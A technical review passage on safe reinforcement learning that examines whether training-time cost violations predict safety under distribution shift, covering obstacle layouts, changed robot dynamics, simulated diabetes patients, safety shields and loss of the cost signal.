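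They designed a harder test, in which the agent starts at the centre of the map. During training, the chance that the generator puts an obstacle at a position $x$ falls with its distance $d(x)$ from the centre, and during testing it rises:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x)\propto e^{-\alpha d(x)},\qquad p_{\text{test}}(x)\propto e^{\alpha d(x)}.$$

The same rule places the goal. Moeini and colleagues prove that as $\alpha$ grows, the total variation distance between the training and testing distributions approaches 1, which would mean no overlap. Their experiments used $\alpha=0.5$, which leaves some overlap. On their 9×9 grid, with straight-line distance, the formula puts the goal in one of the 37 cells nearest the centre 72% of the time in training and 23% in testing. The total variation distance for the goal's position alone is about 0.49. Whole layouts differ more because each grid also has 25 obstacles,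 but the agent will have met some obstacles near the edge during training.

Position is a misleading cue in this test. In training, the formula makes the central cell about 17 times as likely as a corner cell to be chosen for an obstacle, and in testing the ratio is reversed. The agent senses its own position, so it could learn in training that the edge is usually safe and then head into the most dangerous part of the test map.

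The agent has no lidar, however, so it finds out where the obstacles are only by incurring costs. The test therefore measures how quickly an agent stops repeating its mistakes in an unfamiliar place, whereas the lava grids measure whether a policy recognises visible hazards in a new arrangement.

Moeini and colleagues use in-context reinforcement learning to make this possible. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, but the policy receives a record of its earlier episodes in the same layout, including their costs. The standard CRAX policies have no such memory. Their method, SCARED, trains one network on many layouts and cost limits and penalizes episodes that exceed the limit. In the edge layouts, its cost fell and its reward rose over successive episodes. At most limits, nearly all of its episodes stayed within the limit.

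*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety filter to SCARED. Four networks predict how much more cost the agent will incur in the episode if it takes a given action, and the filter uses the highest prediction, $\hat Q$. If the agent has $B$ left of its cost limit, the filter multiplies the action's weight by

$$e^{-\max(0,\ \hat Q-B)}.$$

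In this basic form, the filter makes dangerous actions less likely but does not forbid them. An action within the remaining limit keeps all of its weight, and one that would exceed the limit by 2 keeps about 14%.

Kwon and colleagues tested both versions on 100 edge layouts, with the grid agent and simulated Point and Car robots, and measured the mean cost per episode.

| Environment | SCARED | SCARED with filter | Episodes averaged |
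|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 1.66 | 0.87 | All 50 |
| Point | 4.0 | 2.99 | 3 to 15 |
| Car | 2.95 | 2.37 | 2 to 15 |

The last column matters for Point and Car because the filter raised the cost in the episodes that these averages leave out. In a separate comparison across cost limits, which averaged over the whole adaptation period, the filter lowered the cost by 44.1% in the grid but only by 2.1% for Point and 1.0% for Car. The smaller figures are more relevant for a physical robot in an unfamiliar room, because its first episodes can do as much harm as any other.

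Kwon and colleagues also checked the cost predictions in the edge layouts. Each prediction should be at least as high as the next step's cost plus the lowest prediction for the rest of the episode. The predictions met a discounted version of this condition on about 90% of steps for Point and Car, but on only 72% in the grid. The filter helped most in the grid, so a higher pass rate did not go with a larger safety benefit.

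All these costs were measured in the same edge layouts, so they can be used to compare methods there. They do not show how much safety a policy lost between centre and edge, because measuring that loss would also require its cost in new layouts near the centre. They also cannot show whether the policy with the lower cost in training was safer at the edge.

### Whether training violations teach hazard recognition

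A high count of training violations could mean that an agent has encountered many hazards and learned to recognise them, or that it is learning badly. Some violations are useful because most agents learn about hazards by entering them. In the lava grids, the blocker's classifier would have had no examples of a catastrophic move if the agent had never entered the lava during training.

A count of violations does not show how varied they were. An agent that enters a red lava cell 1,000 times in the same grid can learn where that cell is. An agent that enters lava once in each of 1,000 grids has the same count, but it has evidence that red cells are dangerous wherever they appear. This is consistent with OATML's observation that agents tend to generalise better after training in a wide variety of environments.

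An algorithm also has to learn effectively from its violations. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the blocker learned from records that the DQN had already produced, so adding it required no further lava entries. The DQN had the same training record with and without the blocker, but different rates of catastrophe in new grids. No training-time metric could have predicted this difference, because its value would have been the same in both cases.

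The ensemble's nine networks trained independently, so together they would have entered the lava about nine times as often during training as a single network. Ranking by total violations would put the ensemble far behind the single DQN, although the ensemble was safer in new grids. Cost rate, the average number of violations per step, would be about the same for both, so it would not have favoured the ensemble either.

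The final-policy score on the training layouts was no better as a guide. Once every agent has a perfect score, the score cannot rank them, and they could still behave very differently in a new grid.

The comparisons by Moeini and colleagues suggest that the kind of violation matters. One of their baselines, Safe AD, trains a network to imitate the complete learning histories of other agents. For Point and Car, these histories ran to between 2 and 5 million steps and deliberately included both the high-cost early episodes and the nearly safe later ones. Even with many recorded violations and examples of how agents had reduced them, the network's cost did not fall over successive episodes in the edge layouts, though its reward improved.

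In the grid, Safe AD reduced its cost, but more slowly than SCARED. A variant trained on an optimal policy's episodes with random errors added did not generalise to the edge layouts. Moeini and colleagues explain that these random changes to the actions did not show an agent exploring and learning to avoid obstacles. Training on mistakes that an agent later corrects may therefore work better than training on random ones, although the two sets of training data also differed in other ways.

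Violations late in training are a stronger sign of poor learning than early ones, but only if the layouts are new. In Safety Gym, a high cost near the end of training means the agent still drives into hazards in new layouts. In the lava grids, late violations could have come from exploration alone, because the DQNs kept choosing at least 5% of their training actions at random and could still enter lava after their preferred moves had become perfect.

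To find out how a trained agent behaves in an unseen layout, the experimenter has to keep some layouts out of training. Scoring only the agent's first episode in each training layout could mostly measure an agent that had barely begun to learn. If each of the million training episodes used one of 1,000 layouts picked at random, the agent would typically have encountered every layout within about 7,500 episodes, or the first 0.75% of training.

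## Hazard avoidance under changed dynamics

A frozen policy can enter hazards that it avoided in training if the floor is more slippery or the robot is heavier. How large a change this takes depends on the policy's safety margin.

Suppose the Point robot drives towards a hazard at 1 metre per second and its policy brakes 0.3 metres from the edge. A robot that decelerates at $a$ metres per second squared needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop from speed $v$. On the training floor $a$ is 2, so the robot needs 0.25 metres and stops 5 centimetres short of the hazard. If friction halves, $a$ falls to 1, so the robot needs 0.5 metres and stops 20 centimetres inside the hazard. If this happens four times per episode and the robot takes 15 steps to get out each time, the cost per episode rises from 0 to 60, over a limit of 25.

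This robot's braking can weaken by up to a sixth before the robot touches the hazard, so a smaller change would have had no effect. A policy that brakes a metre away could lose three quarters of its braking before the robot touched the hazard. Both policies have a cost of 0 on the training floor, so their costs there do not show this difference.

### How far the expected cost can move

A general bound limits how much a fixed policy's expected cost can change when the dynamics change. Let $P$ be the training dynamics and $P'$ the new ones. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between their next-state distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of next states. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the probability of any outcome of a single step changes by at most 0.1 percentage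 points.

Let $V(s)$ be the policy's expected discounted cost from state $s$ onwards under $P$. The derivation switches the transitions from $P$ to $P'$ one at a time, beginning with the first, and adds up the changes:

1. If each step costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$, then $V(s)$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.
2. Switching one transition changes the average of $V$ over the next states by at most $\varepsilon$ times the range of $V$, or $\varepsilon\,c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.
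3. The transition out of step $t$ affects only the costs from step $t+1$ onwards, so its effect on the total carries a discount of $\gamma^{t+1}$.

The sum over all transitions gives

$$\big|J_C^{P'}(\pi)-J_C^{P}(\pi)\big|\ \le\ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\frac{\varepsilon\,c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\ =\ \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $c_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is $0.99\times0.001/0.0001=9.9$. A robot that spends 2.5% of its steps in hazards, evenly spread over time, has a discounted cost of about 2.5. Under this bound, a change of 0.1 percentage points per step could therefore multiply the robot's cost by about five.

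An extreme case comes close to the bound. Suppose a robot incurs no cost under $P$, but under $P'$ it has a 0.1% chance at each step of falling into a pit, where it stays and incurs a cost of 1 on every later step. Its discounted cost rises from 0 to about 9.0.

The bound is usually loose, partly because most hazards are less severe than this pit. If a robot can always get out of a hazard, and slipping into one adds at most 40 to its later cost, the relevant range of $V$ is 40 instead of 100, and the bound falls to about 4. The bound is also loose because $\varepsilon$ measures the change in dynamics at the worst state and action, while a policy may rarely visit the states where the dynamics have changed most.

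The bound is often useless in a physics simulator. Many simulators are deterministic, so each state and action leads to exactly one next state. If lower friction moves that next state by even a millimetre, the two distributions have no outcome in common and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the same value a much larger shift would give. The bound is then 9,900, although a discounted sum of 0-or-1 costs cannot exceed 100. The bound passes that maximum once $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.0101.

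Without discounting, the same argument gives a bound of $\varepsilon\,T(T-1)/2$ for an episode of $T$ steps, or about 500 for 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon=0.001$. The corresponding bound for a new layout generator grows only in proportion to $T$, because an episode draws its layout once. Changed dynamics act on every transition, and each altered transition can affect all later steps.

### Distance below the limit

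The difference $d-J_C(\pi)$ is how much a policy's expected cost can rise before it exceeds the limit. If this difference is larger than the bound, the policy is guaranteed to stay within the limit. But the guarantee covers only very small changes in dynamics. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a discounted limit of 2.5, it holds only for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.00025, even for a policy that never enters a hazard.

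A policy that maximizes reward within a cost limit usually ends up at or just below that limit, because incurring more cost would let it earn more reward. Almost any change in dynamics that raises the policy's cost will then push it over the limit.

Some algorithms keep costs well below the limit. Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO-Lag with SAC-Lag, which also adjusts a penalty but reuses stored experience, on four tasks with a cost limit of 25. SAC-Lag finished with an average cost of 5.4 on Point Goal and 0.4 on a task where a four-legged robot must obey a speed limit. PPO-Lag used most of the allowed cost on both tasks and earned more reward. Both algorithms met the limit, but on Point Goal SAC-Lag's cost could rise by 19.6 without exceeding it, while PPO-Lag's could hardly rise at all.

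The final policy's average cost shows this difference, but a pass mark and cumulative overshoot do not.

A designer can add a safety margin by training under a stricter limit than the real one. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lag with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward substantially more than raising it to 35 increased it, so this kind of margin can sacrifice a lot of reward.

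How far a policy's cost is below the limit also doesn't directly measure how far the policy stays from hazards. With a limit of 25, a policy that passes every hazard with a centimetre to spare has a cost of 0, while one that deliberately drives through one hazard for 20 steps and stays half a metre away from the rest has a cost of 20. On a slippery floor, the first could slide into every hazard it passes while the second's cost hardly changes. A low cost is therefore some evidence of robustness, but experimenters still have to test the policy under changed dynamics.

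### Changing a robot's mass and friction

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) ran this test with the Point robot in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They first trained agents called guides, which had no goal to reach. Each guide earned a bonus for moving, so that it would not stand still, and had to keep its cost within a limit. Most guides learned to stay within the limit. Zubia and colleagues then scaled the robot's mass and friction by eight factors each, from 0.5 to 1.5, and measured every guide's cost under all 64 combinations.

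Disturbing the guide's actions during training was expected to prepare it for changed dynamics. In one method, the robot carried out a mixture of the chosen action and random noise, with a weight $\alpha$ on the noise. In another, an adversary trained to raise the cost disturbed the actions. A third method rewarded the guide for choosing more varied actions. Random noise can teach a policy to keep further from hazards, because an action meant to take the robot close to a hazard will sometimes take it into the hazard instead.

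The table gives the average and then the worst cost over the 64 combinations for some of the guides with random noise. The first task has one hazard, the second has five, and the third has eight hazards and eight vases.

| Noise weight | One hazard (limit 5) | Five hazards (limit 8) | Hazards and vases (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316.7 / 805.1 | 268.6 / 862.6 | 89.3 / 536.9 |
| 0.12 | 438.1 / 873.5 | 179.2 / 842.8 | 34.2 / 89.7 |
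| 0.23 | 0.2 / 2.3 | 21.5 / 91.3 | 126.5 / 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 0.1 / 3.2 | 18.1 / 95.7 | 168.2 / 859.0 |

In the first task, the guide without noise had an average cost 63 times its limit. Two guides with noise stayed within the limit under every combination, and no other guide in the study did so in any task. In the other two tasks, none of the 15 guides with published costs met the limit even on average, although several had far lower costs than the guide without noise.

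More noise did not always help. In the third task, the guide with a noise weight of 0.29 did worse than the guide with none. Zubia and colleagues warn that they trained only one batch of guides, so nobody can rank the noise weights from these figures. Their baselines support this warning, since in the first task the guide with an entropy weight of zero had an average cost of 9.7 and the guide with a noise weight of zero had an average cost of 316.7. If both trained without any disturbance, chance differences between runs could be as large as the apparent differences in the table.

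These results test a final-policy metric, because they compare a guide's cost under the training dynamics with its cost under new ones. Meeting the cost limit in training predicted later safety poorly. Most guides met it, but their average costs under the new dynamics ranged from 0.1 to several hundred. The study published no totals for the guides' violations during training, so it cannot test a training-time metric in the same way. Such a metric could mislead here, because noise may push a guide into more hazards while it learns but still leave it with a safer final policy.

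Zubia and colleagues also prove that a policy stays safe after transfer if it is safe under all dynamics within a distance $\delta$ of the training dynamics and the new dynamics lie within that distance. The theorem requires a mapping from the new task's observations to the old ones that loses nothing relevant to safety, and a limit that is no stricter than before. It assumes the policy is already this robust, and gives no general way for a designer to calculate how much noise produces a given $\delta$. If $\delta$ is large enough to cover the real floor, there may also be no useful policy that is safe under all dynamics within that distance.

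The guides served to train another agent, the student, to reach a goal under the new dynamics. In each episode, the student acted until it incurred a cost, and then the guide took over. With the mass at 1.5 times its training value and the friction at half, a guide trained with noise kept the student almost free of violations from the first epoch. Hardly any other test of changed dynamics measures violations during training after the shift.

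A guide that is safe by itself does not always rescue a student well. In the one-hazard task, the guide with a noise weight of 0.29 never exceeded a cost of 3.2. But when it had to rescue a student that sampled its actions from a learned distribution, the student's first-epoch cost under the worst dynamics was 195% higher than that of a student learning from scratch. With a deterministic student, the cost was 62.8% lower even in the worst case. The guide may have had little training in the positions and speeds at which the sampling student handed over control.

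### One training patient, nine unseen patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated people with diabetes to study a shift in many hidden quantities at once, rather than just mass and friction. The dynamics here are the body's response to food and insulin, which differs between patients in ways the agent cannot observe directly.

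Every five minutes, the agent recommends a dose of insulin, a meal, both or neither. Its observations include a noisy glucose reading, the insulin still active in the body and the time of the next meal. The cost rises when glucose is too low or too high, with a heavier penalty for low glucose, which is the more urgent danger. Each algorithm had a cost limit of 100 per simulated day.

Kwon and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms in three settings: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. For each setting, they trained separate policies for children, adolescents and adults, using one virtual patient from each group. They trained for 5 million steps, or about 47 simulated years, with each of three seeds. They then froze the policies and tested each on the other nine patients in its group.

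They scored the tests with clinical measures instead of the training cost. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The risk index gives more weight to dangerous readings. For a glucose level $G$, the risk at one moment is

$$r=10\,\big[1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\big)\big]^2,$$

and the index is its average over time. The risk is zero at about 112, about 7.7 at either end of the target range, and over 18 at 54, which counts as severely low.

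| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
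| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safe values. Every algorithm except PCPO met both thresholds on the training patients, but none met either on the unseen patients. CPO's time in range fell from 87.3% to 76.7%, so its patients went from spending about three hours a day outside the range to more than five and a half.

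PCPO kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time in both patient groups. It was the only algorithm that improved on the unseen patients, by 2 points of time in range, because it had never learned to control glucose. A small drop between training and test therefore doesn't show by itself that an algorithm is safe. FOCOPS had the largest drop, 12.7 points, but still did better on unseen patients than four of the other algorithms that had learned the task. The ranking of the algorithms changed less than their scores did, and a rank correlation can measure how much the ranking changed.

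The gap might have causes other than the new dynamics, such as episode length. The agents trained in one-day episodes but were tested over seven days, so errors might have built up. In an appendix, however, Kwon and colleagues state that they also measured performance on the training patients over seven days. If this applies to the main comparison, episode length cannot explain the difference between the two groups. It could still have lowered both groups' scores, and only a one-day test of the same policies would show by how much. Extra days do not automatically raise the scores, as they would a total cost, because both measures are averages over time.

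The unseen patients may also be harder to control than the three training patients. Training a separate policy on each unseen patient would show what score is achievable for that patient. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the roughly 10-point drop comes from the transfer and how much from any difference in difficulty. Training on only one patient is also a severe test, and policies trained on many patients might have lost less.

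Even without an added shield, the simulator rejects insulin when the glucose reading is below 70 and limits how often the patient can eat or take a dose. The scores on unseen patients therefore depend partly on these protections, and the policies might have done worse without them.

Kwon and colleagues score the same frozen policies before and after the shift, so their results can be used to test a final-policy metric. But they report clinical scores instead of the constrained cost, and a policy could stay within its cost limit on a new patient while spending less time in range, or the reverse. They check that cost rises with the risk index across policies, although their appendix describes a positive correlation and calls it negative. They publish training costs only as curves averaged over seeds and age groups, so a reader could estimate a training-time score for each algorithm but could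 not compare a particular run's training costs with its later safety.

### A shield that predicts glucose

A policy could be adapted to a new patient's dynamics by continuing to train it on that patient. Kwon and colleagues rule this out as unethical because safety violations during training would harm the patient. Instead, they keep the policy frozen and add a safety filter that forecasts how each action would affect the patient.

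The forecasts come from several neural networks, each of which has learned a different pattern of glucose change from simulated patients. For a new patient, the shield finds the weighted combination of patterns that best fits recent readings. It then pairs each of the policy's most likely insulin doses with every possible meal size and predicts glucose over the next two hours. If predicted glucose falls below 80 or rises too high, the shield makes that action much less likely. With the mildest penalty tested, the action keeps less than 1% of its original weight relative to the others.

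The threshold of 80 is 10 above the clinical limit of 70 because the forecasts contain errors, typically of about 4.4. Kwon and colleagues prove that this kind of margin works if the forecasts are reliable. If the forecast has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ of never overestimating glucose by more than 10 during the two hours, then an action that the shield permits has at least the same probability of keeping glucose at or above 70.

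The guarantee has gaps in practice. Its premise has to hold for the new patient, whose body has different dynamics. The shield makes bad actions unlikely but doesn't forbid them, and it switches the forecasts off when glucose is between 60 and 80 because small errors in that range made it overreact. Even if each two-hour period had only an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a week would be 57%.

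The table shows how many percentage points of time in range the shield added.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

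The paper's summary reports gains of 13 to 14 points for CPO and PPO-Lag, but these come from the most favourable of the three settings. It also reports an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1 diabetes, but the average over all eight algorithms is 4.5. The published figure fits only if CUP and PCPO, which got slightly worse, are left out. CRPO's gain of 11.8 points may also be unreliable, because its shielded scores have a reported spread of zero, which is unlikely with three independent seeds.

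Averaged over the three settings, shielded CPO kept unseen patients in range about 87% of the time, almost the same as unshielded CPO on its training patients. PPO-Lag, CRPO and RCPO also recovered their training scores. CUP and FOCOPS, which had the best time in range on the training patients, remained 8 to 10 points below their training scores. This comparison is rough because the unshielded scores implied by the shield experiments differ from those in the main comparison by up to three points.

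PCPO shows why a shield cannot repair every policy. The shield mostly chooses among actions to which the policy already assigns high probability, so it has few good options if those actions are all poor. A simpler shield with fixed rules sometimes did better for such policies because it could overrule them. With better policies, the fixed rules often made control worse. They prescribed a large insulin dose for high glucose, which made glucose fall too far, and then a meal, which raised it again.

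The forecasting shield sometimes made glucose less stable too. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, the variation in glucose relative to its mean rose by 4 to 5.5 points for PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag, even as their time in range improved. Kwon and colleagues add that unannounced meals or sudden stress could make the forecasts wrong.

### Inferring the new dynamics while acting

The diabetes shield uses information about the new patient, but the policy it constrains does not. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) give both the shield and the policy information about the current dynamics. The robots' dynamics depend on a hidden parameter $\phi$, such as friction or gravity, that can change between episodes.

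A model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions $g_1,\dots,g_k$ that it has learned beforehand:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

As the robot moves, the method recalculates the weights $b_i$ to fit the transitions it has just recorded. These weights differ between slippery and rough floors, and the policy receives them as additional inputs. The policy can therefore brake earlier on a slippery floor for the same lidar reading, even though the network's parameters stay frozen. The policy described earlier, which always braked 0.3 metres from the hazard, had no information about the floor.

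The shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would take the robot, and rejects those that come too close to a hazard. It sets the required distance from its recent prediction errors, using a technique called conformal prediction. In the standard version, the shield sorts its last $t$ errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position $\lceil (t+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$ as its margin. With 99 past errors and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The next error will stay within this margin with a probability of at least 95%, provided that all orderings of the past errors and the next one are equally likely.

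A sudden change of floor breaks that condition because the latest errors are larger than the earlier ones. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues therefore use a version that adjusts the margin as new errors arrive. This version reacts only to past errors, so a robot is probably least protected in the first moments on a new surface.

The method also discourages dangerous behaviour during training. An extra term in the policy update pushes the policy away from groups of similar actions that it is likely to choose and that lead to high future cost. This term provably does not change which policy is best among those that never violate the constraint, so it does not reduce reward once the agent is perfectly safe.

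In Safety-Gymnasium tasks with hidden parameters that the agent had not encountered in training, they report a better balance of reward and safety than the comparison methods, with a modest increase in computing time. Their constraint applies to the long-run cost per step under each value of $\phi$, so a good result on rough floors cannot offset a bad one on slippery floors. The cost rate over training has the same unit, so the two are easy to compare, but it describes an agent that is still learning, while the long-run cost describes a trained, shielded policy. An experimenter would also have to run the policy under the new dynamics without the shield to find out whether either score predicts the safety of the policy itself.

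## Removing the cost signal at test time

A frozen policy that takes only observations as input behaves the same with or without the cost signal. If an experimenter turns off cost reporting and runs the Point robot for another 1,000 episodes, the expected number of hazard steps stays the same, and any difference from earlier episodes is sampling error.

This test therefore adds no new information about the policy. With reporting off, the log shows a cost of zero, so the policy can look perfectly safe unless the experimenter counts hazard steps separately. The ordinary final-policy test already estimates such a policy's expected cost without the signal, and a training-time metric is useful only to the extent that it predicts that cost.

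Removing the cost signal matters when the signal is an input to the policy, to a learning algorithm that is still running, or to a component outside the policy that affects the robot's behaviour. In the transfer experiments of Zubia and colleagues, for example, a cost triggered the handover from student to guide. Without that signal, the student would stay in control inside the hazard.

### Policies that receive their remaining allowance

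Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add one number to the policy's observation: the share of the cost limit that the agent has not yet used in the current episode. This number, $z$, starts at 1. After a step with cost $c$ it becomes

$$z'=\frac{z-c/d}{\gamma},$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. Their experiments used $\gamma=1$, so $z$ was simply the unused share. Once $z$ falls below zero, training replaces the reward with a fixed penalty on every step. The aim is a policy that keeps every episode within the limit, which is stricter than keeping the average within it.

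If the cost limit is 25 and a robot has already spent 20 steps inside hazards, the true value of $z$ is $1-20/25=0.2$, which leaves five steps. If the signal is missing and the software treats it as zero cost, $z$ stays at 1, and the policy acts as if it had all 25 steps left. Suppose training has produced a policy that takes any short cut with 20 hazard steps as long as $z$ is at least 0.8. With the signal, it takes one such short cut per episode, for a total cost of 20, but without the signal it takes every one it reaches, and five of them bring the total to 100, four times the limit. If $\gamma$ is below 1, $z$ would even grow, because the update divides by $\gamma$ at every step.

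Sootla and colleagues have evidence that their policies respond to $z$. They trained policies with a limit of 60, then changed only the starting value of $z$ to match a limit of 40 or 80. The policies performed about as well as policies trained for those limits, although some episodes exceeded the new limit. This response is useful when $z$ is correct, but an incorrect value can also change what the robot does.

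A designer could have the software supply a cautious value for $z$ when the signal fails. Zero is the natural choice, since in training it meant that any further cost would break the limit. A negative value is probably worse, even though it looks more cautious. Once $z$ fell below zero in training, it could never recover and every action earned the same penalty, so the agent had no reason to learn to avoid hazards and, if anything, had a reason to end the episode early.

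The closest published experiment leaves the input $z$ out of training instead of removing it at test time. In a double-pendulum task with a limit of 40, policies trained without $z$ did the task much worse but also incurred much less cost. Sootla and colleagues think these policies hedged by leaving part of the limit unused. A policy that loses $z$ only after training has had no chance to learn such caution, so it could become reckless.

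In a single-pendulum task, leaving $z$ out of training did little harm. Every test episode started from nearly the same position, so the allowance left at any moment was similar across episodes, and the policy did not need it as an input.

In their paper on Simmer, Sootla and colleagues describe a situation in which the policy does need $z$. Two routes to a goal cross inside a hazard, and each is within the limit. Suppose the first incurs a cost of 20 before the crossing and 5 after it, and the second incurs 5 before and 20 after. Each route totals 25, but a robot that arrives by the first and leaves by the second incurs 40. At the crossing, $z$ is 0.2 for a robot that took the first route and 0.8 for one that took the second. If $z$ is stuck at 1, the policy receives a value it never received there in training, and nobody can predict which way it will go.

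A training-time metric cannot reveal this dependence, because the signal was working throughout training. The average cost in a final-policy test can't either, but the share of test episodes with any cost at all is informative. Until the first unsafe step of an episode, a working signal and a missing one both read zero, so the policy gets the same inputs and behaves in the same way. Removal can therefore affect only the episodes that have some cost. If their share is $p$, each episode has $T$ steps, and a step costs at most 1, then

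$$J_C^{\text{no signal}}(\pi)\le pT.$$

A policy that enters a hazard in 1% of its 1,000-step episodes with the signal has an expected cost of at most 10 without it. A policy that spends 20 steps in hazards in every episode has $p = 1$, so its bound is 1,000, the maximum possible cost of an episode. Both policies meet a cost limit of 25 while the signal works.

### Agents that find obstacles through their costs

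Removing the cost signal at test time can deprive an in-context agent of more than its remaining cost allowance. The SCARED agent of Moeini and colleagues also receives the costs of earlier steps in its record of those steps. A separate input shows the allowance left in the current episode, and the software subtracts each new cost from it.

In the grid version of their task, the agent can locate obstacles only by incurring costs. Without the cost signal, obstacles and empty cells look the same in the agent's record, so no method could work out where the obstacles are. The agent could rely only on where obstacles usually were in training, which is misleading in the edge layouts.

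The simulated Point and Car robots in the same study have no lidar, but they sense their own speed and acceleration. If an obstacle is solid, the policy might detect a collision from the sudden stop instead of the missing cost signal. It would need to have learned this during training, which did little to encourage it because the cost signal carried the same information more directly.

Moeini and colleagues' published ablations vary the length of the agent's record, the size of its network and the optimisation method, but the agent always receives its costs. The most relevant ablation shortened the record from 1,500 steps to 150, or from 50 full episodes to five in the grid. SCARED did worse with the short record, but shortening it removed old positions and rewards along with old costs, so the result does not show how much the costs alone contributed.

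An experimenter could test how much the agent relies on the cost signal without retraining it. One run would set every cost in the record to zero but keep the allowance correct, to measure how far the agent relies on past costs to locate obstacles. A second would keep the record correct but freeze the allowance at its starting value. A third would make both changes, as a real failure of the signal would. In all three runs, the experimenter would count obstacle entries separately.

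The usual final-policy scores, when reported per episode, can suggest how an agent would perform without the cost signal. If its cost falls from 5 in its first episode to 1 in its twentieth, most of its safety in the later episodes comes from what it has learned since entering the environment. Its cost without the signal would probably be closer to 5. This is only a rough estimate, because the agent also starts to learn within its first episode, and because finding the goal could shorten its later routes even if it learned nothing about obstacles. Neither an average over all 20 episodes nor a cost rate over training would show the difference.

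### Learning on reward alone

If the agent is still learning when the cost signal disappears, the loss affects training from the next update. A Lagrangian method increases $J_R(\pi)-\lambda(J_C(\pi)-d)$. When every recorded cost is zero, the second term is the same for all policies, so the update only increases reward, however large the multiplier $\lambda$ is. CPO predicts zero cost for every candidate policy, so its constraint always appears satisfied. CRPO never switches to its cost-reducing updates.

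The fine also falls while the signal is missing. With a step size of 0.01 and a limit of 25, it drops by 0.25 per update, so a fine of 1 reaches zero after four updates. If the signal then returns and the robot averages 60 hazard steps per episode, the fine rises by 0.35 per update and takes three updates to get back to 1. A short failure can therefore leave the fine too small for some time after the signal returns.

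How quickly reward alone undoes avoidance depends on the policy that learning starts from. Recall the invented choice between a short cut with a reward of 1 and a cost of 50 and a detour with neither. The limit of 25 allows the short cut half the time. Let the policy take the short cut with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is the parameter that learning adjusts. The gradient of expected reward is $p(1-p)$. With a step size of 1, a policy that starts with probability $p_0$ reaches the limit after about

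$$\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}-\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

updates.

| Starting probability of the short cut | Starting cost | Updates until cost reaches 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1,013 |

The agent must take the short cut to learn that it earns more reward, so a policy that rarely takes it changes slowly. All three policies meet the limit at the start, but the safest one stays within it about 200 times as long as the first. In this example, the final policy's average cost predicts how long avoidance lasts, whereas merely meeting the limit does not. This pattern is less regular in real networks because they share parameters between situations, so one rewarding trip through a hazard can make the robot more likely to enter others.

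In some tasks, reward alone favours safe behaviour. In a balancing task, the agent earns most when the pole is upright, which is also the safest position, so learning on reward alone would tend to keep it there. But avoidance can fade even when entering a hazard brings no extra reward. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes how this happens. As a deep Q-network learns to avoid a catastrophe, it visits the dangerous states less often, and examples of them become rare in its training data. Updates for other states keep changing the shared parameters, and the network's low value estimates for the dangerous states can drift upwards. Eventually the agent returns to those states and repeats the catastrophe.

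Without the cost signal, the agent can keep making this mistake and never learn from it, whereas an agent that still received the signal would correct the mistake after another violation.

The remedy that Lipton and colleagues propose is a second network, which learns from past catastrophes to estimate the probability $F(s)$ that one is near. The agent then learns its action values from the target

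$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s'),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the "fear". This suggests a partial defence against a missing signal. If engineers freeze the second network before deployment, it can go on penalising dangerous states when the environment no longer does. It would cover only the kinds of danger that the agent had already met.

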